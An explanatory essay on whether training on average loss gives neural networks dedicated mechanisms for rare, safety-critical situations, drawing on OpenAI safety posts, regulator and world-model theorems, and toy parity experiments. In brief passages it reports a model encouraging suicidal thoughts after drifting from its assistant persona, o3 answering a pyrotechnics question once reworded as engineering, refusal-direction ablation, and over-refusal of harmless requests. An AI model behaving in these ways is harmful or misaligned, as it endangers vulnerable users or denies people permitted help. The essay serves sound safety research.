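# Whether rare but safety-critical behaviors get dedicated mechanisms under expected-loss training

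## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train a neural network by running it on examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce its average error. Each situation influences that average in proportion to how often it occurs, so one that appears once in a million examples has little effect, even if a mistake there could kill someone. Researchers in AI safety therefore ask whether a trained network has dedicated mechanisms for situations that are both rare and dangerous, or only the mechanisms it learned from common ones.

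OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a person who enthusiastically tells a chatbot that they can drive around the clock, having realized they are invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT might miss the danger, treat the message as play and reinforce the belief by exploring it. A good reply would explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. But the message doesn't ask for anything harmful, and it has none of the words that usually mark an emergency. The question is what in the network would produce a warning in response to such a message.

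In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. After further training aimed at these conversations, the share of acceptable replies on a deliberately hard test of mental-health conversations rose from 27% to 92%. Developers can therefore greatly change a model's behavior in rare situations. But the score doesn't show what changed inside the model, so it doesn't show how the model would behave in conversations unlike those in the test.

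### What the average counts

The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. The expected loss is its average over the training distribution, meaning the mix of situations that training supplies:

$$L = \sum_s p(s)\,\ell(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the frequency of situation $s$ and $\ell(s)$ is the loss in it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, write the expected loss of a language model in much this way, as a sum over skills, each weighted by the fraction of inputs that rely on it. (They assume for simplicity that no input relies on more than one skill.)

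A skill's value to training is then how often it is needed times how much it reduces the loss each time. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million inputs and the right behavior reduces the loss there by 5 units, that behavior contributes 0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005. If an ordinary skill, such as placing commas, matters once in a hundred inputs and reduces the loss by 0.01 units each time, it contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, twenty times as much.

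Language models mostly learn from cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Saving 5 units on one token is already a lot, because it means going from a probability below 1% to near certainty. To match the commas, the rare behavior would have to save 100 units, which on a single token would require a starting probability below 10⁻⁴³. Savings add up over the tokens of a long answer, so the gap can narrow, but the loss still doesn't include the harm a bad answer causes.

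Training accounts for harm only if developers write it into the loss or into the reward, the score that a model learns to raise in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) defines the reward as the product of two grades, $r = h \cdot s$. The grade $h$ measures helpfulness from 0 to 1, and $s$ measures compliance with the safety policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for none. The reward therefore reflects how severe a violation is, but it can't fall below zero. A severe violation scores 0 however helpful the answer is, and whether it would hurt one person or a thousand. A perfectly safe but useless answer also scores 0. How often a kind of prompt appears still matters, because the model practices only on the prompts it gets.

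Averages can mislead even when the data is made up entirely of safety examples. Suppose a developer retrains a model for a new task, and the loss rises by 2 units on 5% of the safety prompts and stays the same on the rest. The mean rises by only 0.1, so a rule that caps the mean rise at 0.1 would let the model through. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves the general version of this and proposes capping the fraction of safety examples that get worse by more than a set amount. The main experiments set that cap at 5%. In principle, a model could then fail on every example of a kind of emergency that makes up 2% of the safety data and still meet the cap, although the smoothed version used in training is stricter.

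### Rare in which distribution?

A chat model's training has two main phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then train it on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and usually add some reinforcement learning. A behavior that is rare in one phase may not be rare in the other, or when people use the model.

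Most companies don't publish the proportions of their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists every source. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning of the chat version used 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295, or 5.1%, came from safety datasets. The share was 10.3% in preference tuning. An older recipe from the same institute, in *Tulu 3* (2024), had 11.8% in supervised fine-tuning. The 5.1% is about a hundred times the 0.05% of ChatGPT messages that show signs of suicidal thinking, but the two figures count different things in different products, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The 5.1% also includes more than refusals, in which a model declines a request. One of the datasets, described in *WildGuard* (2024), mixes harmful prompts with benign ones and refusals with compliances.

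Still, refusing an openly harmful request is rare in daily use but fairly common in post-training, and the proportion of refusal examples also affects the model's behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers added refusal examples until general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, nearly doubled, though the test had only a few dozen items.

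Unusual variants remain rare after all this. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges. The model may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), covers risk that becomes visible only gradually, in cases OpenAI calls "uncommon, but critically important to get right". Some variants are missing because nobody would think to write them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that people seldom write examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The sleepless driver is also an unusual variant, because the emergency lacks the usual signs.

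### Four things a network might contain

After training, the network may contain a dedicated mechanism, which is a part that mainly serves one behavior and without which that behavior fails or weakens. For the message about driving, it would be a component that responds to signs of mania and makes the reply more cautious.

Alternatively, the reply may come from general structure, meaning parts of the network that serve many behaviors and also produce the rare one. A model might need no dedicated mechanism if it has learned from ordinary text that sleepless people crash cars and already answers most messages with some concern for the person writing.

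A patch is a narrow dedicated mechanism tied to surface signs of the training examples, and it fails or misfires when those signs change. A model that gives a hotline number whenever a message contains the words "I want to die" has a patch, which doesn't help the driver. *DataRx* (2026) hints at how patches might form. Adding a few good safety examples to fine-tuning sharply reduced the success of attacks on the model, but adding more sometimes raised it again, possibly because a narrow selection had made the model overfit to local patterns of risk.

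Alternatively, the network may have no mechanism specific to the case. Its reply then follows ordinary patterns in text, where cheerful messages tend to get cheerful answers.

Whether a mechanism is dedicated or shared doesn't determine how robust it is. A dedicated part that only rare inputs exercise can decay, or start out badly shaped, while barely affecting the average loss. Common inputs exercise shared structure all the time, so damage to it raises the loss and training repairs it. This is a reason to expect shared structure to be sturdy, but it doesn't guarantee it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how the internal activity of three open models varies as the models play different characters, and found one main axis with the default assistant near one end. Helpful and harmless behavior both depend on the position along this axis, so it is a clear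 case of shared structure. But when Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, its position drifted away from the assistant end over the conversation, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

### How researchers look for a mechanism

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these numbers, often as a direction. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activations lie along that direction. The usual way to find a direction is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of cases and subtract one average from the other. Lu and colleagues had their models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, and again as the default assistant. The axis is the average for the default assistant minus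 the average for the roles.

A direction found this way may be a mere by-product, so researchers intervene. In ablation, they remove or silence part of the network, or erase a direction from the activations, and see whether the behavior fails. To call the part dedicated, they must also check that other behaviors survive. The best-known ablation result is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which traces refusals to one direction. Researchers can also do the reverse and induce the behavior by adding the direction where it would normally be absent. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other characters more readily; when they kept activations within a normal range, harmful replies became less frequent. A third approach is to change the input. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical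 question about setting off pyrotechnics in two wordings. The model answered in full when the question was worded as an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded slightly more malicious, which is how a patch would behave. Lastly, researchers look for false alarms. *aiXamine* (2025) tests for over-refusal with harmless prompts such as "how to kill a Python process", where a mechanism that reacts to the word "kill" would wrongly trigger a refusal.

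False alarms matter more for rare behaviors than for common ones. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one message in ten thousand is a true case, a detector that catches every true case and misfires on 1% of the other messages raises about a hundred false alarms for each true one. The same arithmetic applies during training. The rare behavior in the earlier calculation reduced expected loss by 0.000005. If its mechanism also adds 0.001 units of loss on one ordinary input in a hundred, that raises expected loss by 0.00001, twice the reduction, and training will tend to weaken the mechanism.

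These tests have limits. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) took a refusal direction derived from generic harmful requests and intervened on it in replies to people with suicidal thoughts. An automatic count of refusals can misjudge such replies, since they may contain both refusal-like language and real support. Behavioral tests also cover too few inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that developers may test a system on thousands or millions of inputs before it meets billions. If scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, tests on common inputs alone cannot predict how the system will handle the rest. A failure that occurs once in a million inputs will probably not appear in a test of ten thousand, but it will happen about a thousand times in a billion uses.

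### The pessimistic argument

Put together, the arithmetic and the rarity suggest a gloomy conclusion:

1. Training weights each situation by its frequency.
2. Networks acquire skills roughly in the order of that weight.
3. Safety-critical situations are rare.
4. So networks devote little structure to them.
5. So behavior in them is brittle.

Claim 1 is true by definition for plain expected loss, but it weakens whenever developers include severity in a reward or choose the mix of examples. Claim 2 is a conjecture about learning that Michaud and colleagues assume in their model. Experiments on toy networks with more to learn than they can hold test it directly, and evidence from rare words shows how far it applies to full-size language models. Refusals are relevant to claim 3 because post-training makes them common.

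The step to claim 4 seems weaker than it first appears, because a rare pattern can still occur many times in a very large dataset. A pattern that occupies one token in a million occurs 5.9 million times in 5.9 trillion tokens. Planted triggers, which are phrases that set off a hidden behavior, show how few examples a network may need. Necessity theorems prove that any system that performs well enough must have a certain internal structure. They also bear on this step, provided that "well enough" covers rare situations and not just the average. Research on where chat models compute refusals shows what kind of structure a heavily trained safety behavior gets.

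A shortage of dedicated structure is not enough to establish Claim 5, because general structure might produce the same behaviors. The relevant cases are refusal behavior that affects only the first words of an answer, Go programs that misjudge a rare formation despite otherwise playing superbly, and AI agents in situations their training hardly covered.

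## Theorems that say a good controller must contain a model

The pessimistic argument would fail if every agent needed internal structure for rare situations to perform well. Necessity theorems, which prove that any agent that performs well must have certain internal structure, might show this. But they define good performance differently, and whether they cover rare situations depends on the definition.

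### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a system requires modeling it. They concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

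Their setup has three sets. $S$ contains the states of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft around an airport and the fuel left in their tanks. $R$ contains the actions of the regulator, in this case the control tower, and $Z$ contains the outcomes. A function $\psi$ gives the outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$ of each action in each state. The system is in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, and the regulator's behavior is a table of probabilities $p(r \mid s)$, one for each action in each state. Together these determine how often each outcome occurs, and therefore the entropy of the outcomes:

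$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy measures how much the outcome varies. It is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, $H(Z)$. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping $h: S \to R$, which assigns one action to each state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes action $r_1$ and sometimes $r_2$ in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability toward the action whose outcome is already more common overall makes the outcome frequencies more unequal, which lowers the entropy. But an optimal regulator has already minimized the entropy. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without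 changing the outcome. "Simplest" means only that the regulator has dropped them. Conant and Ashby grant that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, but regard those as unnecessarily complex.

In the theorem, "model" means only the mapping $h$, which critics consider far too weak. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof gives the regulator the state of the system as an input. A device that copied its input to its output would then count as a model of anything, however complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the mapping may be constant, so that the regulator takes the same action in every state. The theorem establishes only that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. The regulator need not do anything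 useful. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats an example of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F (177°C). This thermostat is a good regulator by the theorem's standard because the temperature hardly varies.

### What it costs to ignore a rare state

Even this weak theorem depends on exact optimality, and a small example shows how much depends on the word "exact". A boiler is in its normal state with probability 0.999 and has a pressure surge with probability 0.001. If the controller leaves the valve closed, the boiler runs safely in the normal state and bursts in a surge. If it opens the valve, the boiler runs safely in a surge but shuts down in the normal state. A controller that distinguishes the two states always gets the same outcome, safe running, so its entropy is 0. A controller that ignores surges and keeps the valve closed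 gets

$$H(Z) = -0.999\log_2 0.999 - 0.001\log_2 0.001 \approx 0.0014 + 0.0100 = 0.0114 \text{ bits}$$

To match the optimum exactly, a controller must tell a surge from normal running. But a controller that bursts the boiler at every surge can still come within 0.02 bits of the optimum. If a surge occurs only once in a million times, the gap from ignoring it shrinks to about 0.00002 bits.

Entropy gives a rare state somewhat more weight than a plain average would, because $-\log_2 p$ grows as $p$ shrinks. But like expected loss, it doesn't account for how harmful an outcome is, because it depends only on how often outcomes occur. The entropy would still be 0.0114 bits if the second outcome were a flickering lamp instead of an explosion.

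Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Ruffini (2025) summarizes in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. For linear systems, a controller that perfectly and robustly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. This is a substantive notion of a model, but the theorem also assumes perfect control.

Wentworth proposed a repair that anticipates the newer theorems. The regulator receives information in two rounds. It stores a summary $M$ of the first round, and the second round determines which decision problem, or "game", it faces. Suppose the regulator must play optimally while storing as little as possible. Suppose also that the games are varied enough that, whenever two first-round inputs imply different probabilities for the system's states, the best action differs in at least one game. Then $M$ must encode exactly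 the state probabilities implied by the first-round input.

Because the upcoming game is unknown, an optimal regulator can't discard anything that some game will require. If even one game requires a distinction, the regulator must keep it, even if that game almost never comes up. But a regulator allowed to fall slightly short of the optimum can discard whatever only the rare games require.

### Agents that must do well on every goal

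Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, replaced exact optimality with a bound on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance. Their environments have finitely many states and actions, and the agent sees the current state in full. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent must satisfy, for every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$,

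$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible ways of behaving. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, on each goal separately.

From the choices of such an agent, an observer can reconstruct the transition probabilities of the environment, with an error of at most

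$$\left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is short for $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The method is to offer the agent bets. The observer picks a state, an action and a possible next state, and gives the agent the goal of returning to that state and taking that action $n$ times. With its first move the agent also commits itself to one of two results: either at most $k$ of the attempts will lead to the chosen next state, or more than $k$ will. A competent agent commits to the likelier result. The observer repeats this for each $k$ from 0 to $n$ and notes where the agent switches. If the true probability is 0.3 and $n$ is 100, the switch comes at about 30, so the observer can infer the probability without looking inside the agent.

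This theorem does cover rare states, because a goal can include any state. Even if an agent ordinarily reaches some state once in a million steps, some goals require it to go there, and the bound applies equally to those goals.

The bound guarantees much less about rare outcomes of common actions. Suppose a vehicle's brakes fail once in a thousand uses, so that $P = 0.001$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the formula allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent could treat brake failure as impossible and still be well within the bound. To bring the permitted error down to 0.001, the agent would have to handle goals with a depth of about 2,200. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with any regret, or with a limited horizon, may not need to learn some low-probability transitions.

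They also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model. Such an agent has to identify the best action, but the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

Two later papers relax other assumptions but still require good performance throughout. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state. Random choice makes the reconstruction less accurate, and the proof for such agents requires $\delta$ below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, but the agent must still be near-optimal on each goal in the set.

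Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to find out which of several environments they are in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state. If an agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value for every goal in every environment, its memory must differ between the two when it reaches that state, provided that

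$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma^T g$$

Here $g$ is the value lost by a wrong action, $\gamma^T$ is a discount for how late the state comes, and $\rho$ is a lower bound on the probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the state. The result holds however rare an environment is, because the agent must do well in every environment. But a state that is rarely reached within its environment has a small $\rho$, which a smaller $\varepsilon$ must offset. If $g$ is 1 and discounting is negligible, a state that the agent always reaches forces a distinction whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. For a state reached once in a thousand runs, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0005.

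Yamin and colleagues tested the theorem in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. In one version of the world the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. An agent without memory reached the right end in 19% of runs, and agents with memory in 75% to 88%. Once an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back to the fork, a simple classifier could identify the version from the agent's internal state with at least 97% accuracy. The classifier did no better than chance on the agent without memory. This confirms that competence can require internal structure, but the fork was on the way to every goal, so the experiment doesn't test a fork that agents seldom reach.

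### Agents that do well on average

A bound for every goal is a strong assumption to make about a trained network. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that regret is low on average over a distribution of tests, which is much closer to what training on expected loss provides.

The tests are again bets. In the basic case an agent chooses between two bets, exactly one of which will win. The better one wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12 - m$, where $m$ is called the margin. If the agent picks the worse bet with probability $w$, then Nayebi's lemma gives its regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success rate:

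$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Low regret therefore means few wrong choices, except where the two bets are almost equally good. Nayebi averages regret over many tests, so a low average implies that the agent seldom picks the worse bet on tests with a clear answer. If the agent sees the full state, an observer can again reconstruct the transition probabilities, but the error is only guaranteed to be low on average across transitions.

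An agent that always fails in a rare situation can have the same average regret as one that makes occasional mistakes everywhere. Suppose that 0.1% of the tests concern a rare situation, each with a margin of 1/4, and that the agent gets all of them wrong. On each it wins 25% of the time when it could have won 75%. By the lemma, its regret on each is $4 \times \tfrac14 \div (1 + \tfrac12) = \tfrac23$, which adds $0.001 \times \tfrac23 \approx 0.0007$ to the average over all tests. If all the tests had this margin, an agent that understood every situation equally well but got one test in a thousand wrong at random would have the same average regret.

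Nayebi's own bound for groups of tests has the same weakness. It limits how often the agent's memory can merge two histories that call for opposite, clear-cut bets. If a group makes up a fraction $p$ of the tests and the margins are at least 1/4, that frequency is at most $3\bar\delta/p$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. With an average regret of 1%, the bound is 0.06 for a group that makes up half the tests. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the tests, the bound is 30, which is uninformative because a frequency can't exceed 1.

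The theorems guarantee even less about rare outcomes. If an agent bets on whether the brakes will fail the next time, "no" is the right answer both when they never fail and when they fail once in a thousand uses. Nayebi proves that simple bets like this can't, in general, reveal the underlying probabilities. Having the agent choose between the same bet and lotteries with many different chances of winning solves this problem. But with a thousand evenly spaced lotteries, only one has a chance of winning below 0.001. An agent that believes the brakes never fail chooses wrongly only on that lottery, which raises its average regret by 0.0005.

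An experiment by Richens and colleagues shows the gap between average and worst-case performance in trained agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on trajectories of different lengths. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the regret bound in their theorem never held. Their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. A low average error indicates a broadly accurate picture of what an agent has learned, but it doesn't rule out a large error in a single transition. The environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so getting one completely wrong would raise an average over all of them by only 0.0005.

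### Models that an observer attributes

Some simple machines do their job with no apparent model, which is a problem for any theorem that all good regulators have one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, address this by changing what it means to have a model. They consider a deterministic agent coupled to a deterministic environment, and a "good set" of acceptable combined states. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset that the coupled system never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. The beliefs at any moment are the set of environment states compatible with the agent's internal state, and they change with each sensor reading as a reasoner's beliefs should.

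This definition contains no probabilities. If the system can get from the collection into a rare state, that state must also belong to the collection, and regulation must succeed there. The premise is therefore as strict as one could want for rare situations, but the conclusion is weak. Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the world is in one of the acceptable states, but this model is trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue. The theorem covers both, and the attributed beliefs depend partly on the observer's choice to describe the system this way.

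A safety-critical system can, like a doorstop, work without a model of what it controls. A delivery robot with a motor too weak to exceed walking pace won't injure a child who runs out from behind a parked van, even if it can't represent children or vans, because its behavior is safe in every case. On this view, good performance in a rare situation is not evidence of a mechanism for that situation, and researchers would still have to examine the system's internals to find out whether it has one.

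Ruffini defines regulation by how much more compressible the world's output is with the regulator on than with it off. If the regulator shortens the compressed output by $\Delta$ bits, explanations in which the regulator and the world share much less than $\Delta$ bits of information become exponentially unlikely. Shared information is a property of the two systems, whereas the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues describe depend on an observer's stance. But it is a single total, so a regulator could share thousands of bits with its world that are all about common situations.

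### The assumption that training does not supply

An argument from these theorems to rare situations needs two premises. The first is that any agent that performs well enough in a rare situation must contain the relevant information. The worst-case theorems support this premise when the situation is a state the agent can reach and the right action there depends on recognizing it. The second is that training produces agents that perform that well. This premise fails because training on expected loss lowers an average, and an agent can have a very good average despite a regret of 1 in a situation that has a thousandth of the weight in that average.

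Developers can narrow the gap by making the rare cases more common in training. In the betting example, constant failure on the rare tests raised the average loss by only 0.0007 because they made up 0.1% of the total. At 5.1%, the share of safety prompts in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, the same failure would raise it by 0.034, and the training pressure to remove the failure would be much stronger. This helps only with situations that developers think to include. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

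Even if training did supply the worst-case assumption, a dedicated mechanism wouldn't follow. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior encodes a model of its environment. They say this doesn't show how the agent uses the model, and the proof doesn't show where in the network the information is. It could be in one removable part or spread through structure that also serves every other behavior.

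Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that a broad range of tasks tests rare states indirectly, most clearly when the tasks are long. If a hazard comes up independently with probability 0.001 at each step, an agent that works for 1,000 steps will meet it at least once in 63% of its attempts. If mishandling the hazard ruins the task, an agent that can't handle it succeeds at most 37% of the time, which is incompatible with either a worst-case bound or a low average. An agent that performs well on such tasks must therefore be able to handle the hazard. But at one in a million per step, the hazard disturbs only 0.1% of the same tasks, so ignoring it barely affects the average score. The argument also requires that the score counts the damage, which it won't if the harm falls on someone outside the task.

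Richens and colleagues offer a second version of the reply. Their proof doesn't use every possible goal, and they suggest that some sets of simple tasks require enough knowledge of the world to generalize, in principle, to any task. But the set in their proof still contains goals for each combination of state, action and next state, so some of the goals test rare states specifically. Each transition probability in their environments is also a separate number, so an agent could know the probabilities of all the common transitions and none of the others.

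Common tasks can teach an agent about rare states only if both obey the same regularities. For example, a driver who understands friction on wet roads can work out how a car will behave on ice. Neural networks do learn regularities of this kind, so the reply may often be right about them. But it is then a claim about how networks generalize, which the theorems don't prove. Such generalization can't be taken for granted, since strong Go programs play well over hundreds of moves and still misread one rare formation. Whether a network handles rare states also depends heavily on the order in which it learns its skills and on what it leaves out when it can't learn everything.

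## Small networks with more to learn than they can hold

It is hard to tell how rarity affects what a large model learns, because nobody has a full list of its skills or knows how often each one is useful. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they set how often each skill is needed and give a small network more to learn than it can hold. In one experiment the network doesn't learn the rarest skills, while in another it learns them in a way that overlaps with other skills, which makes the rare ones easier to disrupt.

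### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues built a task out of 500 separate problems. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position identifies the problem. The other 100 bits are random. Each problem uses a fixed set of three of these random bits, and the answer is their parity, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The network must learn from examples which three bits matter. Using only two of them doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the third.

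The problem frequencies follow a power law, with the $k$-th most common problem appearing in proportion to $k^{-1.4}$. The most common problem makes up about 35% of the inputs, and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

On each problem, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped abruptly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, so the average loss over all 500 problems fell smoothly and didn't show which problems the network could solve. The training time needed to learn a problem of frequency $p$ scaled roughly as $p^{-0.81}$, so the rarest problem, which is about 6,000 times rarer than the most common one, takes over 1,000 times as long to learn. Smaller networks learned fewer problems, again mostly the frequent ones, but the pattern was noisier, possibly because the random starting weights influenced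 which problems they learned.

In some runs, the networks went over a fixed set of examples many times. The average loss on new inputs could then reach its lowest point before the network had learned every problem. Developers commonly keep the version with the lowest average loss, which in these runs lacked skills that a later version had.

### How unlearned skills produce a scaling law

As networks grow, their average loss tends to fall along a regular curve, called a scaling law. Michaud and colleagues derive such a curve from the skills that a network hasn't learned. Suppose a fraction $p_k$ of inputs requires skill $k$, with

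$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the fractions add up to 1. The loss on an input is $a$ if the network has the skill and a larger number $b$ if it doesn't. A network that has learned the $n$ most frequent skills then has the expected loss

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

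If every skill takes up the same number of weights, $C$, a network with $N$ weights has room for $n = N/C$ skills. The excess loss, $L_n - a$, therefore falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.4$, as in the parity task, and a network has room for 10,000 skills. The 10,000th skill comes up once in 1.2 million inputs and the 20,000th once in 3.3 million. Replacing the 10,000th skill with the 20,000th would raise the average loss, so a network that minimizes this loss never learns the 20,000th, however long it trains. This holds even if the 10,000th skill is formatting a bibliography and the 20,000th is recognizing a gas leak, because $b - a$ measures prediction error and doesn't include the harm from an explosion. All the skills beyond the 10,000th together affect 2.0% of inputs. Doubling the size of the network makes room for the 20,000th skill and lowers that share to 1.5%.

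The example assumes that every skill reduces the loss by the same amount per use. The gas-leak skill is 2.6 times rarer than the bibliography skill, so the network would learn it instead if it reduced the loss by more than 2.6 times as much per use. A developer could therefore get the network to learn the gas-leak skill by tripling the loss on gas-leak inputs. Rarer skills would need a larger factor, about 630 for the millionth skill.

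A lack of examples can also keep a network from learning a skill. For this case, Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill requires some minimum number of examples in the training set, so learning a skill depends on how many times it occurs rather than on its share of the data.

### Frequent skills delay rare ones

Skills compete during training, although the derivation treats them as learned separately. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity problems, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare problem only after it had finished learning the common one. It then took roughly twice as long to learn the rare problem as the common one, although the frequencies alone would suggest ten times as long.

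To explain this, Liu and colleagues use a simplified model in which each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the average loss, so learning time grows roughly as $1/p$. Other optimizers rescale these changes. In the extreme case, an optimizer moves every weight by the same amount, and the gradient determines only whether each weight moves up or down. Where a common skill and a rare one require opposite changes, the weight moves in the direction that helps the common skill, because that skill's gradient is larger. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient disappears and the rare skill determines the direction, so the delay in learning the rare skill is about the same however rare it is. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, falls between these two cases.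 The choice of optimizer also affects how well language models learn rare words.

An even simpler version of the model describes the competition in one equation. If $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall speed and $N_0$ stands for wasted effort. The sum in the denominator includes every other unfinished skill, so each of them slows down skill $i$. With two skills at 95% and 5% of the inputs, the network has learned only about 21% of the rare skill by the time it has learned 99% of the common one. If no effort is wasted, learning of the rare skill starts at 5% of full speed and has by then reached about 80%.

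Longer training eventually overcomes a delay in learning a skill, but not a lack of room in the network. Liu and colleagues also simulated up to 100 skills in a space of only 10 dimensions, so the skills' directions had to overlap. The network never learned some skills, and it ended up worse than random guessing on others because changes that helped the dominant skills harmed them. In the scaling-law derivation, a network simply lacks the skills it misses, but these simulations show that training on common situations can also teach a network to do the wrong thing in a rare one. For example, matching a user's enthusiasm serves a chatbot well in most cheerful conversations, but with the sleepless driver it is worse than choosing randomly between caution and encouragement.

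### Rare skills built from common parts

Parity problems are unusual in that solving one barely helps with another. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the theory to skills that build on each other. The time to learn skill $q$, given the set $I$ of skills that the network already has, is

$$T_q(I) \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

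Here $p_q$ is the fraction of inputs that require the skill, alone or as part of something larger, and $\kappa_q(I)$ is the difficulty of learning it given $I$. Their example is a network that has to compute $x^8$. This may be hard to learn directly, but a network that has learned to square a number only needs to apply squaring three times.

In this theory, frequency determines the order of learning only among equally difficult skills. When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity problems of equal complexity, it tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. They also trained a network on 32 problems that each combined a private parity with a parity shared by other problems. The loss on one of these problems fell in two steps, first when the network learned the private parity and again when it learned the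 shared parity.

A network can therefore learn a rare skill early if the skill is made up of common parts. Suppose one skill comes up once in a million inputs but is close to what the network already knows, so its difficulty is 1. Another comes up ten times as often but must be learned from scratch, so its difficulty is 50. By the formula, the rarer skill takes a fifth as long to learn. Warning the sleepless driver may be a skill of this kind, since ordinary text covers most of what it requires.

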